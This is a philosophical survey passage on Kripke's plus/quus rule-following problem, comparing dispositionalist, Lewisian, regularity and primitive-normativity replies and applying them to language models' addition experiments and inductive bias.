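Warren's solution to the error problem is to count only some of the woman's dispositions. She means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum and this disposition meets three conditions, which Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out roughly as follows:

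- She has the disposition in normal situations, in which nothing inside or outside her is interfering with her general cognitive functioning. (She is not drunk or exhausted, for example.)
- The disposition is general, which means that she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of these situations.
- Her answer is stable, which means that the proportion of other answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts.

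If someone forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth column of a long sum, Warren can say that she has made a mistake, because in normal situations she nearly always carries it. Warren's conditions don't mention meaning, but Berg wonders whether the word "interfering" implicitly relies on it, since oxygen also affects her answers and nobody counts oxygen as interference. On this point, Warren appeals to the circumstances in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which included plenty of oxygen.

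The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a more general circularity objection. Even if the woman meets all of Warren's conditions, she might mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly. To exclude the second possibility, Warren's description of normal situations would have to rule out her meaning any of infinitely many rival functions. It is hard to see how it could do this without including the claim that she means addition.

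Warren could reply that, on his theory, to mean addition is to have the right disposition, so someone with that disposition can't mean anything else. This would be a fair reply to the charge as stated, but he would still need a reason to believe that to mean addition is to have this disposition rather than some other.

Berg also thinks that the stability condition fails to rule out rival functions. One rival, "temporal quaddition", gives the same result as quaddition on the woman's prime-numbered attempts at a sum (the 2nd, 3rd, 5th and so on) and the same result as addition on all the others. The proportion of numbers that are prime approaches zero as the range grows: it is 16.8 per cent for the first 1,000 numbers and about 7.8 per cent for the first million. So if the woman gives the sum every time, the proportion of her answers that conflict with temporal quaddition also approaches zero,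 and she passes the stability test for that function too. Warren could require that she never depart from the right function, but he kept the condition loose because real people make slips.

Warren allows that some errors will occur even in normal situations, and Berg asks what makes them errors if dispositions in normal situations determine meaning. Warren can answer this for occasional errors, since the great majority of a speaker's responses can set the standard for the rest. Systematic errors are harder to explain. Berg adapts an example from Hilary Putnam, in which someone can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elm" in good conditions, while believing that they are different trees and that the word applies to only one of them. Warren's account implies that this person means "elm or beech" by "elm", which seems wrong.

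The pupil who never carries raises the same difficulty. She is sober and well rested, and every time she checks her sum of 19 and 19, she gets 28. Warren has to say that 28 is correct given what she means. But suppose she then counts out 19 apples and another 19, finds that she has 38, and crosses out her written answer. It would be strange to insist that her first answer was right.

In a 2024 response to Kripke, Henry Jackman gives facts like these a role. He argues that Kripke's objections assume an "atomistic" dispositionalism, in which the meaning of a speaker's word depends on an individual disposition to use that word. In a holistic version, all of a speaker's dispositions together determine what she means. The pupil's counting and her readiness to correct herself could then outweigh her habit of writing 28.

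Holism fits the way we ordinarily recognise mistakes. It seems less helpful with finitude, because even the pupil's dispositions taken together don't cover inaccessible numbers. A holist also needs some way to weigh dispositions that conflict. Choosing the interpretation that makes the most of her answers correct would favour some very contrived function that makes all of them correct, including 28. A holist who rejects that function for being contrived is relying on more than dispositions, namely something like Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others.

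### Which dispositions count

Guardo (2021) also asks why some of a speaker's dispositions should fix meaning and others not. The woman may be disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 when sober and 5 when on LSD. She has both dispositions now, even if she never takes the drug. Guardo's Privilege Argument is that the dispositionalist must explain why the sober disposition fixes the meaning of "+" and the other does not.

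A dispositionalist can't just reply that the sober answer is the right one, since the theory has to explain what makes it right. Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't help much either. If these include a larger brain, the woman doesn't have the relevant dispositions. If they include only a long life and an endless supply of paper and pencils, she will keep any habits of error that can't be corrected. A dispositionalist could look for conditions that avoid both problems, but the only reason to prefer them might be that they yield addition. Guardo argues that even if Warren's conditions pick out the sum in every case, Warren has shown only that we mean what we think we mean if those are the dispositions that matter.

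To show that this demand is reasonable, Guardo compares it with the claim that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex. Neuroscientists can give reasons for picking out this region, such as the effects of brain lesions on patients. A dispositionalist might similarly say that other people rely on the woman's sober answers and not on her drugged ones. This is a sensible reason, though it makes what she means depend partly on other people.

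Guardo (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* that the sceptic doesn't need new sums. The sceptic can use a function "grus", where x grus y was equal to x + y in the past but is always 5 from now on. Even if people had, impossibly, already answered every addition problem with the sum, their record would fit grus as well as it fits plus. Guardo concludes that dispositions can't answer the sceptic either, because even a complete display of them would give us no more than this record.

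The argument assumes that dispositions have no "temporal qualification", meaning that they connect questions with answers but don't specify when. A dispositionalist could reject this and say that the woman is disposed to answer 112 to 56 + 56 tomorrow as well as today. Guardo argues that this begs the question against the sceptic, which gives the dilemma its second horn. This horn seems less secure, because we do say that a glass is disposed to break if someone drops it tomorrow, provided its structure doesn't change in the meantime. But even if the woman will say 112 tomorrow, the sceptic can ask why 112 will be correct then, which is the error problem again.

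*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* keeps the appeal to dispositions but gives up criteria for the correct use of words. On this view, meaning is a matter of agreement in speakers' dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, of their stability. People could still communicate, but accepting the view means conceding much of what the sceptic wanted. Someone who adopts it can't say that the pupil's 28 was wrong, only that it differs from what other people say or from what she says at other times.

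### A network's complete table of responses

Some of these difficulties look different for a neural network. Take a language model whose weights are fixed. It reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Suppose that there are 50,000 possible tokens, that the model can take at most 1,000 at a time, and that it always outputs the token to which it gives the highest score, so that the same input always leads to the same output. The number of possible inputs of full length is

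50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

(Shorter inputs add only about one for every 50,000 inputs of the maximum length.) The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, too few to print a table of every input and its output. But the table is finite, and the weights determine every row.

The finitude problem doesn't arise for these inputs. An engineer doesn't have to imagine a larger network, or one with more time, because the existing network has a response to each of them. If each digit takes one token, and the answer has to fit into the same 1,000 positions, there is room to add two numbers of about 330 digits each. A patient person with a pencil could also add numbers of that length, but the network has a definite response to every case within the limit, which the engineer can find by running the network.

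Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, object to appeals to dispositions by asking how someone knows she has a plus rather than a quus disposition. For a network and a sum within the limit, this is fairly easy to check, since a single run on 68 + 57 can rule out Kripke's original quus.

The problem returns beyond the 1,000-token limit. Two 400-digit numbers and their sum don't fit within it, so a function that gives 5 for all such numbers is consistent with the whole table. The engineer could build a version that takes longer inputs, but if it needed new weights, Boghossian could say that she was now studying a different network. Some designs use a formula to supply each token's position, so the same weights can process longer inputs. Blackburn's comparison with the glass works better for these designs.

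The table does not solve the error problem. A row that gives 28 for "19 + 19 =" could record a mistake in addition or the correct result of adding without carrying. If the whole table defines what the network means by "+", no output can be a mistake. If only some rows define it, the engineer needs a reason for choosing those rows. Kripke raised a similar difficulty about machines. The table also has no column for the date, so the output for 56 + 56 will still be 112 after the moment when grus changes to 5, and the table doesn't show whether that output will then be correct.

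### Addition beyond the training length

Barman and colleagues tested how language models extend addition. In one group of experiments, they further trained several small models, each on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a certain length. They then tested each model on new problems of the same lengths and on longer ones, with 2,000 problems in each group. An answer counted only if every digit was correct. The table gives some of the results, averaged over three training runs.

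| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Same lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number encoding | 15 digits | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number encoding | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
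| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, number encoding | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

With plain text, Llama-3.2-1B got 94.4 per cent of sums right on numbers of up to 15 digits, but only about 0.1 per cent on numbers of 16 or 17 digits. The "number encoding" method gave the model extra information about the value of each number and trained it to keep track of features such as carries. The "column labels" method marked which digits belong in the same column but supplied no procedure for carrying. The labels are an inductive bias, which makes a learner favour some rules over others that fit its data equally well. They raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34.2 per cent, which Barman and colleagues treat as good evidence that this type of network can do such sums.

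They also used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. In the plain version of Llama-3.2-1B, a probe identified the last digit of the sum 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With the number encoding, this rose to 84.8 per cent. The model still failed on longer numbers, so having this information in a readable form was not enough for it to add them correctly.

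Another experiment supplied the rule in the prompt. The rule was to add the last digit of each number and any carry, write down the resulting digit, carry the 1 if there was one, and repeat with the remaining digits. For 95 + 17, the model should write 2 and carry 1, then write 1 and carry 1, then write the final carry, which gives 112. The model had to list the state of the calculation at every step and then give the sum. There were 100 problems at each length.

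Qwen3-32B, the best of the models on this test, got 90 per cent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero. And many of the correct sums did not come from the rule. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit answers, only 24 came with a correct series of steps. (An appendix says that even lenient scoring found no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 24, but on either count most of the correct answers came with faulty steps.)

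When adding 55,900 and 40,560, for example, the model removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 at every step, so its last state gave 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Across all lengths up to 50 digits, it removed the right digits in more than 99.9 per cent of steps but wrote the right output digit in only 14.2 per cent. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its last step.

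Barman and colleagues found a similar gap using 500 yes-or-no geometry questions that came with an explicit rule. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 per cent of them correctly, but gave both a correct answer and a sound derivation for only 17.6 per cent.

None of these is a frontier model. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and the Qwen3 models from 2025, and the researchers ran Qwen3 without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. They add that tools or other kinds of training might extend the range further. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. But a single wrong answer is enough to raise the question about meaning, whatever the percentages are.

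### Plus with mistakes, or another rule

Setting aside whether a language model means anything at all, does a model like Qwen3-32B mean plus and make mistakes, or does it follow some other rule correctly? Simple dispositionalism implies that it follows whatever function its outputs define. But the outputs depend on the wording of the prompt. On the same 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B scored 26 per cent when the prompt asked only for the answer, 14 per cent when it asked for a plan and a step-by-step calculation, and 39 per cent when it supplied the rule. So the model has several dispositions towards the same sum, and the dispositionalist has to say which of them determines the rule it follows. This is Guardo's question about privilege, and changes in the prompt are enough to raise it without the LSD example.

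Warren's conditions don't settle the matter either. A network's training is the nearest thing to the circumstances in which its mechanisms developed. By that standard, sums of up to 15 digits would be normal for the plain version of Llama-3.2-1B, and it gives the right answer to the great majority of them. But these dispositions don't determine what it should answer for 16 digits. If 16-digit sums also count as normal, the model doesn't mean addition by "+", because it almost never gives the sum. Anyone who excludes them because the model gets them wrong has already assumed that it means addition. Checking the answer again doesn't help, because a deterministic network repeats its errors exactly.

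Barman and colleagues argue that a model which had learned the rule for addition should extend it to longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually, because extra digits make the problem longer without changing the rule. A fall in accuracy from 94.4 per cent to 0.1 per cent is therefore reasonable evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule. The argument is less convincing for Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy declined over 30 digits, much as a person's might. They also acknowledge that longer sums test whether a model can represent long numbers, and that their probes don't fully separate this from the ability to add. A model might therefore fail at longer sums despite having learned the rule, just as a person who knows how to add may lose her place in a long row of digits.

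A model that has not acquired addition may not have acquired any other rule either. The pupil who never carries follows a rule that an observer can state in a sentence and that predicts her wrong answers, such as 28 for 19 + 19 and 36 for 18 + 28. To say with the same confidence that a model follows a different rule, an observer would need a rule that predicts the model's wrong answers, and accuracy figures don't provide such a rule.

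A holist could look at what else the model does. Barman and colleagues took 214 school word problems and paired each with a second problem that had the same structure but a different story and different quantities. The model had to write a formula for the first problem and then apply its own formula to the second. For example, if a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each, the formula for her daily earnings is (a − b − c)d. Qwen3-32B produced 191 correct formulas. It applied 181 of them correctly to quantities of ordinary size, but only 90 when the largest quantity had 13 digits.

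The correct formulas give a holist some reason to treat the other 101 answers as mistakes, because the model could state the rule it failed to apply. The sceptic will ask what the model means by the minus signs in the formulas, just as he asked the woman what she meant by "count". If we still say that the model means subtraction and sometimes gets it wrong, we are choosing a simple function that fits most of its answers over a complicated one that fits them all.

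## Simplicity and natural similarity

Quus seems a poor account of what anyone means by "+" because its rule changes at 57, whereas someone who adds carries on as before. The philosopher David Lewis thought this reaction contained the right answer to the sceptic. The answer works only if carrying on as before is a real feature of addition, and not just a product of how people describe it.

### Lewis's reply

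Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), considers how an interpreter could work out what someone believes and wants. The interpretation has to fit her behaviour. A state interpreted as an intention to raise her hand, for example, should normally cause her hand to go up. But far too many interpretations fit. Two possible worlds could differ only in whether some emeralds that nobody ever digs up are green or blue, so that she would see and do exactly the same things all her life in either world. An interpreter who thinks she expects these emeralds to be green can swap the two worlds in what he says she expects and wants. He will then say that she expects the emeralds to be blue, and he will predict her behaviour exactly as well as before.

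Lewis concludes that interpreters need a further constraint, a presumption in favour of reasonable beliefs and desires. A woman who looks after her health presumably wants a long life, rather than a long life unless she was born on a Monday and, in that case, a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis calls the odd desire less "eligible" because it involves a less natural property. He holds that naturalness comes in degrees and depends on which things objectively resemble one another. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge. On a common account, the naturalness of any other property depends on how long its definition would be in terms of these. Grue is less natural than green because its definition has to mention green, blue and a date.

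Lewis thinks that addition is more eligible than quaddition in the same way. Neither is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it means either adding or answering 5, depending on the case. So the woman needs no special fact about herself to mean addition. If everything about her fits both functions, she means the more eligible one by default. To mean quaddition, she would have to do something more, such as deciding to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow.

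This proposal handles finitude better than dispositional accounts do. Lewis notes that the woman may not be disposed to add very large numbers, because she might put her homework aside and complain that the problems are too hard. She can still mean addition, since no rival fits her better and the rivals are less natural.

Other evidence can override the presumption, and sometimes should. Someone who deals only with dates between 1904 and 2096 will find that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The simplest way to extend this pattern makes 2100 a leap year, but in the calendar in general use it is not one. Most people who have never thought about 2100 still use "leap year" in the calendar's sense, perhaps because they are ready to accept correction from those who know. Lewis can count this readiness as evidence for the less natural rule. But he does not say how to weigh naturalness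 against fit, and in hard cases, such as the pupil who never carries, the answer depends on that weighting.

### Whether naturalness covers numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Boghossian, who wrote in 2015 that he could see no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both properties and mathematical functions. We can ask how greenness relates to the physical make-up of green things, but nobody would define addition in terms of a physical property such as charge.

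A defender of Lewis could point out that physical laws use addition. If one body has a charge of 68 units and another has 57, together they have 125. This gives addition a connection with fundamental physics that quaddition lacks. But the finitude problem arises from numbers far larger than any quantity in the universe, and it is unclear whether the connection extends to them.

Appeals to naturalness may also have problems outside mathematics. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák, 2022) discusses J. R. G. Williams's argument that comparisons of naturalness fail to exclude some deviant interpretations.

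### Knowing what one means, and what one should say

Kripke and Crispin Wright both objected to a related idea, that the woman meant addition because addition is the simplest hypothesis about her past answers. People don't normally infer what they mean from their past answers. The woman knows straight away that 125 accords with what she meant, without first looking for the best explanation of her old sums.

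Lewis could reply that people need not infer a belief from whatever makes it true. They know that there is water in a glass without doing any chemistry. This seems a good reply to the complaint about inference, but it leaves a problem about a speaker's authority, since we normally take her word for what she means. If her meaning depends on the objective structure of the world, a physicist might know better than she does whether she meant plus or quus, which would be very odd.

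Kripke's more basic complaint about simplicity is that it helps us choose between two hypotheses only if we already understand what they state. The sceptic claims that there is no fact for the hypotheses "she meant plus" and "she meant quus" to be about. Lewis avoids this complaint, at least in theory, because he treats naturalness as part of what it is for a thought to have one content and not another, rather than as evidence for an independent fact about meaning.

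According to the encyclopedia, Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that Lewis's proposal can't meet the normativity condition even if it meets the extensionality condition. One reason to think so is that addition would be just as natural if the woman had meant quaddition. She could accept that addition is more natural and still ask why she should give the more natural answer. Lewis can say that naturalness only helps to fix what she meant, and that she should say 125 because she wants to answer truly or to keep to her earlier meaning. This reply satisfies Boghossian's weak reading of the normativity condition but not Ginsborg's stronger one, because hardly anyone who can add could cite Lewis's natural properties to defend their answer.

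### Ordinary regularity

In *Wittgenstein on Rules* (2023), James R. Shaw defends what he calls a "naive reply", which keeps Lewis's idea that adding is going on in the same way but drops the metaphysics. The sums that the woman did in good conditions go up to 56 + 56 = 112. She could continue with 57 + 56 = 113 and 57 + 57 = 114, or she could answer 5 to both. Shaw says she means addition because it is the most regular continuation of her past answers. He uses "regular" as a schoolchild would. The tides would be fairly regular even if nobody had ever meant anything, so he thinks he can mention regularity without assuming any facts about meaning.

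Shaw objects to Lewis that nobody cares about definitions in terms of fundamental physics when deciding what a speaker means. This seems right, because if physicists found that green had a much longer definition than they had thought, we would not wonder whether earlier speakers had meant grue.

*Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) contains Shaw's replies to three critics. One of them, Ginsborg, imagines a sceptic who grants that addition is the most uniform continuation but asks how a speaker knows she didn't mean the most "quuniform" one, which matches addition below 57 and gives 5 from there on. Shaw answers that this is a demand for justification, whereas his theory is about what meaning consists in. On his view, someone who meets the conditions for meaning addition means it, whether or not she can prove it.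 Ginsborg doesn't accept this separation, because she thinks the whole problem starts from the demand for justification.

Shaw adds an example to show that past use matters in the way he claims. Suppose you learn that a brain injury has made you confuse "+" with "×", even in your memories, and that your old answers were really products. You would conclude that you had meant multiplication, and that the answer fitting your past meaning was 3,876. This is plausible, but it doesn't test the part of the theory that matters here, its appeal to regularity. Addition and multiplication already give different answers for small numbers, so your old answers are enough to show which one you meant.

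Another critic, Miller, asks Shaw how speakers know without inference what they mean, a puzzle he also raises for those who call meaning basic. He thinks judgements about regularity either raise the same puzzle or have too little to do with meaning to help. Shaw replies with the example of a child who sorts even numbers correctly but firmly denies that 66 counts as even "as she means the word". We would conclude that she hasn't yet learned the word "mean". People who have learned it will therefore tend to describe their meanings correctly, without consulting anything. Shaw admits that this explanation doesn't involve regularity, which he uses only for the finitude and error problems.

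The more serious difficulty is whether the regularity is in the woman's marks or in what they mean. Sultanescu (2023), in a review of *Wittgenstein on Rules*, argues that her past answers form the opening part of a function only if her signs already stand for something. Seen as ink on paper, "68 + 57 = 125" doesn't continue her earlier marks more regularly than "68 + 57 = 5" does. It becomes the more regular continuation once we read the numerals as numbers and the plus sign as an operation on them, and the sceptic asks what entitles us to that reading. The tides don't raise this problem because nobody needs to interpret them. Sultanescu suggests keeping the appeal to regularity but giving up the attempt to explain meaning in terms that don't presuppose meaning.

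Oskari Kuusela makes a related objection in the symposium, using Wittgenstein's example. A pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher protests, he says that he went on in the same way. Kuusela takes Wittgenstein's lesson to be that what counts as doing the same depends on the rule, so we can't use sameness to pick out the rule. To show that the pupil is wrong about what is the same, we would need a way of comparing continuations that doesn't depend on the terms we use to describe them.

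### Grue, bleen and plum

Harman (1988) gives a case that looks as if it needs no philosophy at all. Suppose that the values of an unknown function F for 1, 3, 4 and 9 are 2, 6, 8 and 18. Nearly everyone will guess that F(x) = 2x. But the data fit another formula equally well:

F(x) = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 9)

The added product is zero for each of the four known cases. For x = 2 the product is −14, so this formula gives −10, while the doubling rule gives 4. Harman accepts that the doubling rule is simpler, but asks what makes it simpler and why simplicity should be a sign that it is true.

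An obvious answer is that the doubling rule takes fewer symbols to write. The trouble is that the number of symbols depends on the vocabulary, as Nelson Goodman showed by giving grue a partner. Something is bleen if it is blue before the chosen date t or green from then on. In English, both grue and bleen need a date. But someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to explain our words:

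green = grue before t, bleen from t onwards

blue = bleen before t, grue from t onwards

To such a speaker, green would look like the concept that changes course. We can do the same for arithmetic. Let "plum" be a function that gives 5 if both numbers are below 57, and their sum otherwise. In a language that has single words for quus and plum, quus needs no definition, and plus is the function with an awkward break in it:

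plus(x, y) = quus(x, y), if x and y are both smaller than 57

plus(x, y) = plum(x, y), otherwise

Almost everyone feels that this language is perverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* records a remark by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré that people call simple whatever their habits make easy to understand. Our habits certainly explain the feeling, but we still need to ask whether anything else supports it.

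### Description length

Computer science offers a more exact measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Gilboa's *Philosophical Applications of Kolmogorov's Complexity Measure* connects this measure with the old idea that people choose the simplest theory compatible with their evidence. We can apply the measure to a function by taking the length of the shortest program that computes it.

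Program length also depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in language U, and K_V(x) the length of the shortest one in language V, where both languages can express every possible computation. The invariance theorem states that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where c depends on U and V but not on x. The proof is short. Write an interpreter in U, a program that reads and runs programs in V. Put it in front of the shortest V program for x, and the result is a U program for x. It is longer than the V program by the length of the interpreter, which is c.

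The choice of language matters very little for objects that need millions of bits to describe. But it can matter for plus and quus, because both have short programs and c may be larger than the length of either. The following invented lengths are consistent with the theorem if c is at least 30 bits in each direction.

| | Plus | Quus | Simpler function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language U | 10 bits | 40 bits | plus |
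| Language V | 40 bits | 10 bits | quus |

The ranking in U is guaranteed to hold in V only if the gap between the two functions in U is larger than the combined length of two interpreters, the one for V written in U and the one for U written in V. Here the gap is only 30 bits, because quus adds little more to plus than a comparison with 57 and an instruction to output 5. Any realistic interpreter is longer than that.

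The theorem does help against complicated rivals. Suppose a rival departs from addition at a threshold with a million random digits. Stating the threshold takes over three million bits, so the rival will be more complex than plus in any language that doesn't have something of that size built in. But large numbers need not be complicated. The number 10 to the power of 10³⁰ has far too many digits for anyone to write out, yet its description is short. A sceptic needs only one rival, so he can choose this number as a threshold beyond anything the woman could calculate.

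We could measure simplicity only in sensible languages, where plus is simpler than quus, but the sceptic will ask what makes a language sensible. Lewis answers that the world itself favours a vocabulary of natural properties. This is probably the best argument for accepting his metaphysics, although Boghossian's doubt about mathematical functions applies to plus and quus, the very case Lewis needs to settle. Shaw relies only on the ordinary notion of regularity, and a speaker of the quus and plum language might have a different one.

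### The bias of a network

A neural network's design and training procedure already give it an inductive bias towards some functions, so it doesn't have to choose a language. Without this bias, it could learn nothing about new cases. Suppose each input consists of seven digits, each 0 or 1, and each output is 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Training on half of the inputs leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data perfectly, and for any new input, exactly half of them give 1.

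In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues asked how likely a network with random weights is to compute each function before training. They combined this with how well each function fits the data to predict what training would produce. They found a built-in preference for simple functions, measured by how far a function's list of outputs can be compressed. This preference was strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complicated functions. When they changed the settings of the random weights to weaken the preference, the networks generalized less well from data with a simple pattern.

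This is good evidence that training favors some of the functions that fit the data over others, but it doesn't show that the favored functions are the ones people find simple. One of the models that Barman and colleagues trained on addition did well on problems up to the length of its training examples and failed on those just beyond it. The rule for column addition is short in English, but whatever the model learned was evidently easier to reach through training.

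Even a full account of what is simple for a network might not show what its states refer to. In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) discussed the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears, and who could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit". Wright had suggested that psychological simplicity might favour "rabbit". Calvo Garzon argued that this makes sense if people think in something like sentences. But he argued that psychological simplicity favours neither translation if the mind works like a certain kind of recurrent network, which processes words one at a time and carries information forward.

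### A hundred runs of BERT

Bias doesn't always determine a single rule. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples. On new sentence pairs like those in training, all 100 trained models scored nearly the same.

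McCoy and colleagues then used pairs designed to catch out a model that relies on shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are identical. On some of these sentence types the scores varied enormously. With swapped subjects and objects, some runs failed almost completely, while others were right more often than not. The familiar examples had given no warning of this. (Similar scores don't prove that the runs gave the same answers to the familiar pairs, so this is not quite a case of rules that agree on everything so far.)

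BERT is now an old and small model, but later researchers have found the same kind of variation in networks trained to add. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2024) got networks to add numbers much longer than those in their training, but success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the data. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (Oskar van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models and found that most developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. The variation seems to be greatest where the training data least constrain how a model handles new cases, which is where the question of plus and quus arises.

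### Why a rule wins and whether it is correct

Suppose an engineer trains 100 networks on sums of numbers below 57, and 93 of them output 125 for 68 + 57. Inductive bias may explain why the 93 agree, and random details of training may explain why the other seven don't. These explanations describe what caused each network to learn its rule, but they don't show that following the bias makes the 93 right.

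But suppose the engineer finds a design whose bias favours a break at 57, trains it on the same sums, and 93 out of 100 networks answer 5. Nobody would say that 5 had become the correct answer to the problem she set. If 125 is correct in both experiments, the bias is not what makes it correct.

The error problem arises again for the reply that each network has its own concept, fixed by its own training and bias. On that view, the seven are not wrong about addition, because they were never adding, but no network could make a mistake on a new sum.

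Lewis would not have used the causal explanation to justify the presumption in favour of natural contents. He warns against reading his principle as a claim that people are built to take an interest in natural properties. Even if they are, he thinks, that is a psychological fact, whereas the presumption is part of what it is to have a content at all. On his view, a learner biased towards quus-like functions could still mean addition if her states fitted addition and quus equally well. Evidence about the biases of networks therefore can't confirm or refute his theory, though it may help an engineer predict which networks will answer 125.

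## Views that treat correctness or meaning as basic

Much of the appeal of dispositions and natural properties as answers to the sceptic is that we can describe them without mentioning meaning or correctness. Some philosophers doubt that meaning can be explained in such terms, and start from correctness, or from meaning itself, without trying to explain it in other terms.

### A child who goes on

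Of these views, Ginsborg's treats the least as basic. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011), she proposes that someone means addition by "plus" if they are disposed to answer 68 + 57 with 125 and, in answering, take 125 to be appropriate given how they used the word before. They can take it to be appropriate without first grasping a rule.

Suppose a four-year-old girl hears 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues with 10 and 12. She has never heard of adding 2 and could not state any rule, but she thinks that 10 belongs there and protests when her brother says 11. A parrot trained to say "ten" after the same four numbers would share one of her dispositions, but presumably it would not take "ten" to fit what came before. For Ginsborg, taking one's response to fit in this way is what separates speakers who use words with understanding from automata that merely respond.

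In Reiland's account of the view, the disposition determines which rule the girl is following, and the attitude makes her more than a mechanism that happens to conform to it. The disposition must be to make certain sounds or marks, because describing her as "applying" a word would already assume that the word means something. The attitude is a thought that the response is correct, rather than a feeling such as a glow of satisfaction. Ginsborg holds that people can have this thought before they have any idea of a rule, a meaning or a reason.

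Ginsborg bases her reply to the sceptic on this attitude. She holds that the woman can know how to go on without first settling what she meant, and that the woman's ability to take her answers to be appropriate is part of what it is for her to mean addition.

### Does taking an answer to fit settle what fits?

The girl's attitudes fit the same rival rules as her answers. If she can count only to 100, everything she says and takes to be appropriate fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4". Getting past 1000 when she is older won't solve the problem, because her attitudes, like her answers, will still cover only finitely many cases.

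The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Claudine Verheggen, Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, objects that a pattern of responses that a speaker ought to make can fit several interpretations. If Ginsborg relies on dispositions to choose between them, she inherits the problems of dispositionalism. She replies to one of these problems, that a speaker's dispositions are finite, by saying that all dispositions come with ideal conditions. Miller finds this reply inadequate in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019). According to Reiland, his reason is that nobody can specify the right ideal conditions without mentioning what the speaker means or intends.

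Errors are also a problem for Ginsborg's view. *Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg 2020) begins with Wittgenstein's pupil who writes 1004 after 1000. He seems to take 1004 to be appropriate just as sincerely as the girl takes 10 to be. According to the encyclopedia, Ginsborg holds that the correct applications of an expression are those the speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. So 1004 may be correct for this pupil, who is following a different rule. That result is tolerable in his case, but much less so for the pupil who never carries, because she takes 28 to be appropriate for 19 + 19 until she counts the apples. Ginsborg could say that the pupil's attitude after counting is the one that matters. But Ginsborg would then need a reason to prefer some of the pupil's attitudes to others, just as the dispositionalist needed a reason to prefer some dispositions.

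In Sultanescu's example, a visitor sees a sculpture that looks like a table, says "table" and takes this to be appropriate. The visitor satisfies both parts of Ginsborg's account but is wrong. Reiland thinks this objection confuses two kinds of mistake, because the visitor has used the word with its usual meaning and made a factual mistake about the sculpture. But he raises a related problem, in which the visitor knows it is a sculpture and has decided to use "table" for sculptures of tables from now on. She still has her old dispositions towards real tables, and she still takes her response to be appropriate. Ginsborg's account doesn't seem to explain why the visitor has changed the meaning of the word in this case but only made a mistake in the first.

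Adrian Haddock applied the sceptic's method to the attitude itself. An answer is "quorrect" if it is correct until some time t and not correct afterwards. Haddock asks what makes it the case that the girl takes 10 to be correct rather than quorrect. Ginsborg answers that the concept of correctness is a special case that the sceptic can't reinterpret in this way. Reiland thinks she needs to say more, and suggests that she might treat the concept as innate and explain its evolution. This could explain why people have some such concept, but it would not obviously rule out quorrectness, since the sceptic can choose a time t later than all of evolution so far.

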